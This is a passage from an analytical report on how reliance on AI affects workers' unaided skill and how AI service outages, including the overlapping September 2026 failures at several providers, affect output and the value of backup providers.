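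The clinics switched the AI on and off by date, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to the tool. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size could be small.

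### Other reasons detection might have fallen

Patients in the later period were more often men, who have adenomas more often, but they were also slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely. Adjusting for age and sex left the result almost unchanged. However, the records lacked a reason for the examination in 37% of cases, so the two groups of patients could have differed in other ways.

The clinics also did many more examinations in the second period (1,382, up from 795), mainly because Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022 and the clinics used the freed capacity for people on their waiting lists. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that the heavier workload could have lowered detection by leaving doctors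 tired or short of time. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to test this.

Detection also seems to have been low when doctors used the AI. They found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, more than in examinations without the AI in the same months but less than the 28.4% they found before it was introduced. In an earlier randomised trial, the same device had raised detection by about 20%. A similar gain here would have raised the rate from 28.4% to about 34%. The shortfall could be due to a heavier workload, or to doctors looking less carefully whether or not the AI was on.

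Some of the fall may be regression to the mean. The clinic with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, had the largest drop, 12.1 percentage points. A clinic that has had an unusually good three months tends to do worse in the next three, with or without AI.

Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. An experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite found that doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when an AI was helping. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, describe "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise spotting growths less and focus more on other parts of the job, such as exposing hidden areas of the bowel. A lost skill and a changed habit have the same effect on a patient seen without AI, but a habit is probably quicker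 to change. Reminding doctors that the AI is off may not be enough, though, because they could already see that.

The extra misses may have included few of the most dangerous growths. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination after the AI was introduced as before, although these were rare enough that a modest change could have gone unnoticed. Budzyń and two co-authors, in a reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, called their study hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to test whether the effect is real.

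### Later colonoscopy studies

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

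| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did detectably worse after giving up the AI than before using it. The less experienced doctors appear to have improved, mostly because those who found the most polyps did most of the later examinations. For the experienced doctors, the results are still consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%. The trial therefore makes a lasting loss as large as the Polish one unlikely, but it can't exclude a smaller one.

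Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, like staff whose AI goes down for a day, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once people have worked without AI for a while. Their figures are averages over a whole phase, with a target of at least 100 examinations per doctor, so they wouldn't show a poor first week. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have relied on the AI much, since it didn't help them find more polyps.

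A Japanese study is closer to the Polish one, because its doctors worked with and without AI during the same period. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a hospital with AI in half of its examination units. Detection without AI did not decline. But doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura says studies of deskilling have differed too much in length, participants and methods to allow a definite conclusion.

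The Polish result is a weak reason to refuse the tool, even if it is entirely due to AI. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports on a randomised comparison of US veterans' hospitals covering more than 334,000 colonoscopies. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received an AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, a difference of 4.9 points. If a hospital gained 4.9 points whenever its AI was on and lost 6 whenever it was off, it would still find adenomas in more patients than if it had never adopted the AI, unless the AI was off for more than 45% of examinations. This calculation combines results from very different hospitals, and the Polish clinics didn't see such a gain. But it suggests that a hospital whose AI is rarely off should look for ways to protect its doctors' skill without giving up the AI.

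### Never learning the skill

All of these doctors could do colonoscopies before they used the AI. A new employee who starts with an AI may never learn to do the job without it, which some researchers in medical education call "never-skilling". A refresher course won't help that employee much, because it is designed to restore skills people already learned.

Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, studied high-school pupils who practised mathematics with GPT-4. According to Singh and colleagues, pupils with an unrestricted AI tutor solved more problems during practice, but once the tutor was removed, they scored below classmates who had never used it. A second version of the tutor had safeguards meant to guide pupils through the problem. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*,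 report that this version partly reduced the harm. The design of a training tool therefore matters, and good results during practice don't necessarily show that people are learning.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar experiment with 52 programmers, most of them junior engineers. The participants knew Python but had never used Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. They built two features with Trio, with or without an AI assistant, and then took a quiz they knew was coming. According to Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

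The gap was widest on questions about debugging, which means finding out why code fails. Reviewing AI-written code requires this skill, so a firm whose junior programmers learn mainly by delegating to AI may later have too few people who can check the AI's work.

Anthropic reports that, among participants who had the AI, those who showed stronger mastery used it to understand the code as well as to produce it. They asked follow-up questions, requested explanations, or asked the AI conceptual questions while writing the code themselves. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the most curious or capable may simply have asked more questions. A firm that requires everyone to ask for explanations could therefore see a smaller benefit.

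The loss of understanding is sometimes modest compared with the gain in output. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) describes an experiment by Martin-Lopez and colleagues in which 69 students, researchers and professional developers worked both with and without AI. With AI, the median share of the task they completed more than doubled, while their median score on questions about the resulting code fell from 100% to 87.5%. That is a good trade for a program that will be used only once, but it may not be for a payment system that staff must repair during an outage.

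There is also evidence that trainees can learn from AI. In Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues' *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), doctors who trained with AI scored better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies than doctors who trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, so one or two unusually good trainees could have produced the difference.

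Some firms try to build employees' skills before they come to rely on AI. Singh and colleagues mention that Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before using AI, and that other organisations require people to handle a minimum number of cases without it first. These rules reduce the output of a firm's newest staff, who often gain the most from AI.

### Giving up sooner

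People may also do worse without AI because they stop trying. Liu and colleagues gave participants recruited online a series of fraction or reading problems, some with GPT-5 available in a sidebar. They then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems, any of which participants could skip without penalty.

| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
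|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment had a flaw that exaggerated the effect. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could reach three by copying its answers. The final sample included 185 of the 191 people in the AI group but only 120 of the 163 in the other group, which had lost more of its weakest members. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone before introducing the AI and excluded similar shares of both groups. The gap in problems solved was 6 points, down from 17 in the first experiment, and the difference in skipping could be due to chance.

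Extra skipping could explain at most about half of the gap in each experiment. In the reading test, for example, the AI group's skip rate was 7 points higher and its solve rate was 13 points lower. The rest of the gap came from wrong answers. Some of it may be due to missed practice, because the people without AI had just worked through the earlier problems themselves and seen the correct solution after each mistake.

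How people used the AI seemed to matter here too. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems on their own. Those who said they asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had the AI. Those who had the AI but said they ignored it solved 89%. Ignoring the AI is very unlikely to have made them better than people who never had it, so this group was probably more able or motivated from the start, even though the pretest found no significant differences. The same self-selection could explain part of the gap between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints.

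These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and Liu and colleagues don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or grows with months of use. Participants earned the same whether they solved a problem or skipped it, so they had less reason to keep going than a claims handler with a customer on the phone. If the main problem at work is that staff give up too soon, a firm may be able to reduce it by warning them of an outage and setting realistic targets for that period, which costs much less than retraining.

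### What pilots keep and what they lose

Airlines have automated much of their pilots' work for decades, so evidence on how automation affects people's skills goes back further in aviation than in AI. According to Gan and Gan's summary, Casner and colleagues (2014) found that pilots who rely on cockpit automation retain their manual control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. Such a pilot might still hold a steady course by hand but have more trouble tracking the aircraft's position and planning the next step.

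If office work is similar, a simple drill could make a fallback look more reliable than it is. Loan officers may remember how to enter an application in the old system but struggle to decide which applicants need a closer look. Firms should therefore test staff on difficult cases without the AI's scores and summaries.

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Recent flying practice predicted performance better than total flight experience or the time since flight school. By analogy, a manager who assessed loans for 20 years but has assessed none since the AI arrived may be a worse backup than a junior colleague who assessed ten last week. The comparison was observational, and pilots who fly more often may differ in other ways, so it doesn't prove that giving a rusty pilot the same practice would close the gap.

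In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to include hand flying in ordinary flights and training, citing an increase in manual handling errors. Three years later, a government auditor found that the agency had no process to ensure that pilots kept up this skill and was poorly placed to determine how often they flew by hand. A firm with a policy of regular work without AI could easily have the same problem if it doesn't record who does that work and how well.

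### How much practice, and how fast skill returns

Gan and Gan cite research showing that unused skills fade faster in thinking tasks and tasks that demand accuracy than in physical ones. How long a skill lasts also depends on the initial training, later practice and the complexity of the task. This is a problem for offices, where AI mostly takes over thinking tasks. But people may not need to practise on live cases. In medical education, simulation with deliberate practice has worked better than traditional clinical training for some specific skills.

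Regulators set minimum amounts of practice for a few jobs. A US airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days. A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter, and one who falls short has to complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Operators also practise specified abnormal events and take an operating test every year.

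Seven 8-hour shifts are 56 hours, or about 11% of a full-time quarter of 520 hours. If an office's staff worked without AI for that share of their time, it would lose less than 11% of its output, because they would still produce something. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* cites three field experiments in which AI increased the number of tasks software developers completed by 26% on average. If AI raises an office's output per hour by the same amount, the loss is about 2%. If AI doubles output, the loss is 5.4%, so the same amount of practice reduces output more as the AI improves. Few offices would need every employee to practise this much. The nuclear rule is a regulator's judgement about a dangerous job, so it doesn't show how much practice a claims handler needs.

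Much less is known about how fast skill returns. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial found no lasting loss, but didn't report how doctors did in their first days without the AI. The persistence experiments tested people only within minutes of removing the AI. Gan and Gan point out that none of the evidence from medicine or aviation establishes how long training takes to restore people's ability to find errors unaided.

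No published study seems to have measured how quickly office workers such as claims handlers, loan officers or support agents lose unaided skill after months with an AI, or how quickly they regain it. They may even keep something they learned from the AI, as the support agents who stayed fast during AI outages seem to have done. Without these measurements, it is hard to use the economic models that treat skill as an investment, because the recommended reserve depends on how fast skill fades and how long retraining takes.

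Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling periods without AI and keeping separate records of performance with and without it. A firm could also use these periods to measure how well people recover. It might switch the AI off for one team for two weeks and give the team comparable test cases on the first and tenth working days. A second team that had regularly practised without the AI would do the same cases. If the first team starts well behind the second but catches up by the tenth day, the firm mainly needs extra cover for the start of an outage. If the first team is still behind, the firm needs to train people before the AI fails.

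## What AI outages reveal about dependence

An outage can show how much employees depend on AI, which few firms test by deliberately switching it off. On September 10, 2020, an engineer ran a load test that crashed an AI system that suggested replies for customer-support agents to use. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) reports that the share of chats without any AI suggestions, normally 30% to 40%, rose to almost 100%. The agents hadn't chosen to work without the AI, and the crash presumably had nothing to do with their skill or the difficulty of their chats. Researchers can therefore compare the agents' work during such outages with their work at other times, and attribute much of the difference to the missing AI.

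An outage is a natural experiment because it removes AI access regardless of what users want. If firms chose when to stop using an AI, many would stop when it was least useful, and the loss would look smaller than it is. Researchers still need a fair comparison period. In *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, Xiaoxue He compared share trading during 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 with trading in the same share at the same time of day on the previous five trading days. If trading is always slow at noon, this comparison avoids attributing the slowdown to a noon outage.

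Outages are not perfectly random, however. A service may fail because demand is unusually high. Users may therefore have more work than usual that day, which hides some of the loss. A failure at a cloud company may also disable users' other tools, which makes them look more dependent on AI than they are.

Outage studies measure short-run dependence, meaning how far output falls in the hours or days after people lose the AI. They average over everyone in the group, including people who never used the AI and people who switched to another one. If an outage leaves 20% of a group without AI and their output falls by 30%, the group's output falls by 6%. They also can't measure the value of oversight, because an AI that has stopped responding produces nothing to check.

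### How often AI services fail

*AIDA* (Wu, 2026) presents a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 providers from January 2025 to October 2026. Nearly half occurred at cloud companies and suppliers of developer tools. The other 17 providers make AI models, and Wu counts 709 disruptions at these 17 that affected software developers and lasted between one and 24 hours.

| Providers | Disruptions | Total hours | Average hours |
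|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 303 | 838 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 175 | 887 | 5.1 |
| Six other international companies | 135 | 575 | 4.3 |
| Nine Chinese companies | 96 | 286 | 3.0 |
| All 17 | 709 | 2,587 | 3.6 |

Anthropic had a disruption about every two days and OpenAI about every four. Each company's disruptions add up to a little over 5% of the period. Customers lost less time than that, because many disruptions affect only one product or some requests. The counts depend on what companies disclose. The nine Chinese companies together reported fewer disruptions than OpenAI alone, which could mean that they are more reliable or that they disclose less. Silent errors are counted only if a provider notices and reports them.

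A firm that lost 40% of its output during every OpenAI disruption, as the unprotected firm in the opening example did at its lowest point, would lose about 2.2% of its yearly output. The protections in that example cost 4%, so short disruptions alone would not justify them. Any justification would have to include rarer, longer failures, which these counts leave out. Wu excluded 18 disruptions at Anthropic and OpenAI that lasted more than a day, though these affected administrative and compliance functions, not the models.

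Companies gave no cause in 95% of their status reports. In the rest, they attributed 19% of the disruptions to overload and 27% to a cloud supplier. Both causes are reasons not to treat outages as random.

### Building with AI and running on it

Wu used the registry to study automated trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Operators write programs that look for small profits, for example by buying a token in one market and selling it in another within a single transaction. The blockchain records the release of each program and every trade it makes, so Wu could check whether an AI outage affected the writing of trading software, the trading itself, or both.

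The table shows how many operators released a new trading program around an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI, as a share of the usual number.

| Day | Share of the usual number | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the disruption | 0.67 | 0.49–0.92 |
| One day later | 0.82 | 0.57–1.17 |
| Two days later | 0.66 | 0.51–0.86 |
| Three days later | 1.23 | 0.90–1.69 |

Wu attributes the second dip to the time it takes to finish a program. If the AI fails during final testing, the operator misses that day's release, but if it fails while the operator is still writing the code, the delay appears a day or two later. Over the four days, operators made about 15% fewer releases than usual, a loss of roughly 0.6 of a normal day's releases. They may have caught up after that, and the rebound on day three could be due to chance.

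The figure of 0.67 is for an unusually long disruption. The statistical model assumes that each extra hour reduces releases by the same proportion, about 5%, so a two-hour disruption would reduce them by only about 10%.

These estimates are based on small numbers, as operators released fewer than four such programs a day. When Wu looked only at the hours of isolated disruptions, the fall was 17% and could be due to chance. But the same operators released other kinds of programs at close to the normal rate, so they probably hadn't just stopped working that day. These other programs may need less new code.

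Programs that were already running kept working during AI disruptions. Arbitrage trades, which exploit price differences between markets, ran at 0.99 times their usual rate (confidence interval 0.96 to 1.02). On Base, a second blockchain, trading was also unchanged, but operators created 24% fewer programs directly during OpenAI disruptions. A broader hourly count of new trading programs on Base, which covered disruptions at all the AI companies, did not fall.

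Liquidations, in which a program repays a borrower's debt and takes the collateral at a discount, are an exception. During disruptions, they fell to between about one-fifth and one-half of their usual rate, depending on the comparison. Wu does not explain the drop. Liquidations come in bursts when prices move, and in some comparisons they were already low before the disruption started.

The arbitrage programs almost certainly weren't using a cloud-based language model, because they have to decide on a trade within milliseconds and such a model takes seconds to answer. Their steady trading therefore doesn't show that the operators had good fallbacks.

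A firm should distinguish between AI it uses to build a system and AI it uses to run one. Suppose a retailer's engineers write its checkout software with an AI, and a chatbot using the same AI answers its customers. If the AI goes down for eight hours, the checkout keeps working, though its next update is late, but the chatbot stops answering at once. The retailer can protect its updates by leaving some slack in the schedule, while the chatbot needs a fallback that is ready immediately.

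The distinction is less clear if something else, such as the checkout, breaks during the outage. The engineers then have to repair it without the AI, and a late fix costs far more than a late update. Silent errors also work differently. The retailer can stop a chatbot's wrong answers by switching it off, but faulty code that an AI wrote in March may still be miscalculating prices in September.

### Stock trading during outages

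*Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that US stock trading fell during ChatGPT outages. The fall was larger for companies with news just before or during the outage, and for companies owned largely by institutions that trade often. According to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, the study covered eight outages between February and August 2023, lasting from 18 minutes to four hours, and trading fell only after about 30 minutes. This suggests that investors used ChatGPT to interpret news, not to place orders.

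The size of the fall is less clear. Chong puts it at roughly 10% of average trading volume, and Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, at roughly 6%. Both articles come from the researchers' own university.

Lower trading volume isn't necessarily a loss, because an investor who waits until ChatGPT is back may make the same trade an hour later or avoid a bad one. But Cheng and colleagues also found that trades moved prices less during outages, which is consistent with fewer people trading on good information. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* similarly finds that variance ratios, which compare price movements over longer and shorter periods, rose during ChatGPT outages, implying that prices took longer to reflect new information.

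These results come mostly from a time when an investor who lost ChatGPT had few good alternatives. A March 2026 paper by Runjing Lu, Yongxin Xu and Luka Vulicevic, *Do LLMs Make Markets More Efficient?*, covers ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from March 2023 to November 2025. LeCompte describes the paper's design in *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*. Lu and co-authors look at daily returns after news, rather than at trading within the day as Cheng and colleagues did. They use outages that lasted past the market's close, and separate severe outages at one provider from outages at several.

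That separation matters to a firm deciding whether to pay for a second provider. If prices react normally to news when only ChatGPT is down but slowly when several services are down, investors depend on AI but not on any one supplier. Cheng told Lee that fears of one tool's outage shutting down the market are unwarranted because large institutions use several tools. Using several helps less when providers fail together, as three did in early September 2026.

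### Two studies of Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 over privacy concerns, and the service returned on April 28. The interruption was much longer than any ordinary outage. Two teams of researchers used it to study programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code, and reached opposite conclusions about beginners.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, found that less experienced programmers did more and better work without ChatGPT. But Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found that beginners did considerably less work without it.

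| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Compared Italy with | Austria, France and Spain | France and Portugal |
| Period of the ban studied | Four workdays | Four weeks |
| Main measure of output | Whether a person did any work that day | How much a person did that week |
| All programmers | No clear change | 6.4% less |
| Less experienced | About 8% likelier to be active | 15.2% less |

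Bonabi and colleagues suggest that four days were too few to show the effect, but their own results make this hard to accept as the whole explanation. Output fell most, by 7.9%, in the first week of the ban, which includes Kreitmeir and Raschky's four days. The falls in the next three weeks were 2.9%, 0.7% and 7.4%.

The choice of measure explains some of the difference. A programmer who cuts back from ten code changes a day to six is still active every day, so a yes-or-no measure of activity misses the decline. But Kreitmeir and Raschky report broadly similar results when they measure the amount of work, so the choice of measure doesn't explain all of the difference either.

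The teams also define experience differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky count anyone who joined GitHub in 2017 or later as less experienced, which includes people with six years on the site, while the 15.2% fall is for the newest quarter of users. Mixing beginners with more established users could shrink a fall towards zero but wouldn't turn it into a rise.

The two results conflict less if ChatGPT led beginners to write more code, but of lower quality. Kreitmeir and Raschky have stronger evidence that quality improved during the ban than that quantity increased. The share of proposed code changes that project owners accepted improved most clearly, while two of their three measures of quantity rose by amounts that could be due to chance. Bonabi and colleagues measured only quantity. Beginners might have written less code during the ban but wasted less effort on bad code, although neither study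 tests this directly.

ChatGPT was also much less reliable then. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which it got 52% of 517 programming questions wrong, and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. A firm loses little from an interruption if the AI is wasting its staff's time. Coding tools are far better today, so beginners would probably lose more from a similar ban.

Neither study measured a complete loss of AI. Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a paid coding assistant, and Italian searches for VPNs, which can hide a user's location, jumped after the ban. To test whether programmers switched to Copilot, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in other languages. Output fell by 5.2% in the supported languages and 8.5% in the others. Because this difference could be due to chance, they conclude that few programmers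 switched, but some switching would also produce a smaller fall in the supported languages.

Bonabi and colleagues measured a 6.4% fall when people lost access to ChatGPT, but they describe it as a 6.4% gain from having access. A 6.4% fall corresponds to a 6.8% gain when access returns. Losing a tool may also be worse than never having had it, because people have organised their work around it. The fall is the more useful number for a firm planning for AI failure.

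The ban also affected financial analysts. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found that analysts in Italy used less AI during the ban and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies.

An earlier paper by the same four researchers comes closest to measuring the effect on whole firms. According to Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, shares in Italian firms with more exposure to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7% during the ban. This is far too large to represent four weeks of lost work, since a firm that produced 6.4% less for four weeks would lose about 0.5% of a year's output. Investors may have feared that the restrictions would last or spread, or the shares may have underperformed for other reasons.

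### Support agents who stayed fast

The most encouraging result comes from outages at the customer-support firm, which lasted from a few minutes to a few hours. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared agents' chat times during these outages with their chat times before they had the AI. Agents who had used the AI for only a month were not much faster during outages than before they had it, but after three months of use they were faster.

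| | Change in chat length, compared with before the AI |
|---|---|
| AI working | 10–15% shorter |
| During outages | 15–25% shorter |

The outage estimates are noisy, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that agents may have handled different kinds of chats during outages. The larger improvement during those hours therefore doesn't mean that agents worked better without the AI. The improvement grew as agents gained experience with the AI, and that growth is better evidence of learning than the size of the improvement.

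Agents who had followed the AI's suggestions closely from the start became faster during outages, but those who had often ignored them did not, even after long access. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think agents learned by trying a suggestion and seeing how the customer responded. For example, an agent who sends a suggested question about a payroll problem finds out within a minute whether it helps, and can ask it unprompted next time.

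This differs from the experiment with fraction problems, where people who mainly asked the AI for answers did worse without it. The support agents had months to learn instead of minutes, and they saw the same problems repeatedly. Half of all chats were about either payroll and taxes or account access. Agents may learn something useful by copying a good answer to a question that comes up every day, whereas copying the answer to one fraction problem doesn't help much with the next.

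The agents also kept doing the work themselves. They followed 38% of the AI's suggestions on average, and in about a third of chats it made none. This gave them regular practice working without it, much as van de Sande and colleagues recommend for doctors.

The colonoscopy tool helps in a different way, because seeing one growth marked doesn't necessarily teach a doctor to find the next. The Polish doctors also had less to learn than new support agents. With the AI working, agents with less than a month in the job improved the most, and those with more than a year's experience did not resolve more problems per hour.

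The studies also measure different things. The colonoscopy researchers counted what doctors found, while the outage analysis measured only the length of chats, with no data on whether each chat solved the customer's problem. When the AI was working, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that agents became faster and solved at least as large a share of problems, so their speed during outages may reflect real improvement. But agents who give up sooner also have shorter chats, and the persistence experiments suggest that some people give up sooner after losing an AI.

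The result applies best to firms where AI advises staff who still handle customers. It is less reassuring for a firm whose chatbot now answers most customers alone, because its staff no longer see those chats or learn from them.

### Four days without AI

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines how people adapt when they lose their AI, which data on trades and chats can't show. The researchers asked ten frequent users in South Korea, six of them students, to avoid language models for four working days. The participants wrote 200 diary entries about moments when they wanted to use one.

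Some postponed work until they could use AI again, or dropped it. Postponement would make output fall and then rebound, as the releases of trading programs did, while abandoned work is lost. Others lowered their standards. One graduate student, who normally had ChatGPT correct English messages to a professor, sent them uncorrected. That seems sensible during a short outage, but a firm that counts only messages sent would not notice the lower quality.

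Participants often underestimated how long tasks would take without AI, and one private tutor changed their schedule or worked overtime to cope. Firms that ask staff how they would manage an outage may therefore get overly optimistic answers. Many participants were reluctant to ask people for help because they feared being a burden, although some who did ask found people more helpful than the AI. Managers could cheaply reduce this reluctance by naming someone to answer questions during an outage.

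A junior developer in the study described being unable to catch a bug, and a student said they would not have taken part if a coding assignment had been due that week. But participants said that without AI they understood their work better and felt more ownership of it. Oh and colleagues interpret the difficulties as a sign that people had adapted their work to the AI rather than lost skills. The diaries aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because nobody tested the participants' skills before or after.

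The participants volunteered and knew in advance that they would lose access, so they could put off the hardest tasks. A sudden outage on the day of a deadline would probably be worse.

### The missing records of firms' preparations

None of these studies records how firms had prepared for an outage. Wu's data cover blockchain addresses, and one organisation may control several. The GitHub studies follow individual accounts, and the stock-market studies cannot identify which investors had a second AI. At the support firm, people were already handling every chat, so there was no comparison with a firm that had laid off its human agents.

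An average can therefore hide how valuable a backup would be to a firm. If releases of trading programs fall by a third during an outage, every operator may be releasing a third fewer. Or a third of operators may have stopped completely while the rest switched to another AI without delay. The average is the same in both cases, but a backup would be very valuable in the second.

To find out, researchers would need to record, before an outage, whether each firm had tested a second provider, how many of its staff could do the work unaided, and when they had last done so. They could then compare each firm's output during the outage with its normal output. At the rate of disruptions in Wu's registry, they would not have to wait long. Well-prepared firms may also be better managed, so a stronger test would be to choose a company with many similar branches and give a random half of them a trained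 team and a tested backup. Researchers would also have to measure the branches between outages, because the team and the backup cost money then too.

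## Whether a second AI model is an independent backup

The evidence suggests that a second AI provider covers most outages, but that a second model repeats many of the first one's errors. These shared errors matter when a firm uses the second model to check the first, because the check depends on the two making different mistakes.

### The morning of September 3, 2026

Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had disruptions on the same morning in September 2026. Most of the times below come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*, and the length of Grok's outage comes from eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*.

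| Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6:23 | Errors rise on several Claude models |
| 6:30 | Grok goes down |
| 7:43 | A routing error starts blocking some users of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool |
| 8:17 | OpenAI applies a fix, but errors rise again later |
| 9:16 | Claude recovers |
| 10:07 | Grok recovers |

All three had problems at the same time for at least 34 minutes, from 7:43 to 8:17. The overlap could have been as long as 93 minutes, depending on when OpenAI's second round of errors began and ended. ITPro reports that it ended at 9:15, while Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) gives 9:55.

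How much a backup helped depended on which model the firm used. A firm using Claude with Grok as its backup had trouble with both for 2 hours and 46 minutes. If the backup was ChatGPT, it worked for 80 minutes before OpenAI's problems began. Some users also reported trouble with Google's Gemini, but Google confirmed only a partial fault affecting newly created access keys, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. A firm that had set up Gemini in advance therefore probably had a working backup, but one that signed up that morning may not have.

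The disruptions were also partial. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are down* (2026) reported during the outage that Haiku, Anthropic's cheapest model, seemed unaffected. A firm could therefore have kept a simple chatbot running without changing providers. But having several models available doesn't guarantee a smooth switch. Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several companies, also had problems that morning, which it blamed on the failures of Grok and Claude.

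OpenAI blamed its outage on the routing error. Anthropic described an "infrastructure issue" without naming an outside supplier, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said its Memphis data centre had failed, and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceXAI, but hasn't said whether the Memphis failure affected Claude. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no downtime at their cloud services. Nobody has confirmed a common cause.

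ChatGPT's part in the overlap could easily be a coincidence. Even if the disruptions in Wu's registry occurred independently, Anthropic and OpenAI would both have disruptions at the same time for about 47 hours over 22 months, or around two hours a month. Many of these overlaps would affect only some products.

The seven-minute gap between the Claude and Grok failures is more suspicious. Anthropic has a disruption about every two days, so the chance that one starts within seven minutes of a given Grok outage is about 0.4%. But people noticed this pair because it was striking. If Grok had 30 outages in those 22 months, the chance that at least one would start that close to a Claude disruption is about 12%. The lease makes a shared cause plausible, but the timing doesn't prove it. Charlie Dai, an analyst at Forrester, told ITPro that without a clear cause, firms can't judge how likely it is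 to happen again.

Some users suggested that people who had lost access to Claude and Grok overloaded ChatGPT. OpenAI didn't mention this in its explanation, but something similar may have happened before. In June 2024, a surge in requests pushed Perplexity, an AI search service, over capacity while ChatGPT and Claude were also having outages, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024). Providers that share no equipment can therefore still fail together if enough customers have the same backup plan. A firm can reduce this risk by buying guaranteed capacity, but it then has to pay for the backup all year.

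### What causes outages and what ends them

The main causes stated in Wu's registry were cloud failures (27%), updates or configuration changes (20%), overload (19%), software bugs (15%) and network routing (14%). A faulty update or a bug usually affects only one provider. A cloud failure affects both of a firm's providers only if they rely on the same cloud.

These shares are rough because few status reports give a cause. Companies may also be more willing to name a cause when a supplier is at fault, which would inflate the cloud's share.

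Suppose, pessimistically, that 27% of outages hit both providers. In the earlier example, where each provider is down 1% of the time, the firm would then be without service for about 24 hours a year, compared with 9.5 hours if the providers shared a tenth of their failures and 88 hours if the firm had only one provider. The second provider would still remove almost three-quarters of the downtime.

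Firms without a second provider have to wait for the first to fix the problem. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, examined 156 severe incidents in Microsoft's own AI service between April and June 2025 and recorded the first action that worked in each.

| What engineers did | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Watched, but changed nothing | 75 | 48% |
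| Made an urgent change to code or settings | 44 | 28% |
| Added capacity | 15 | 10% |
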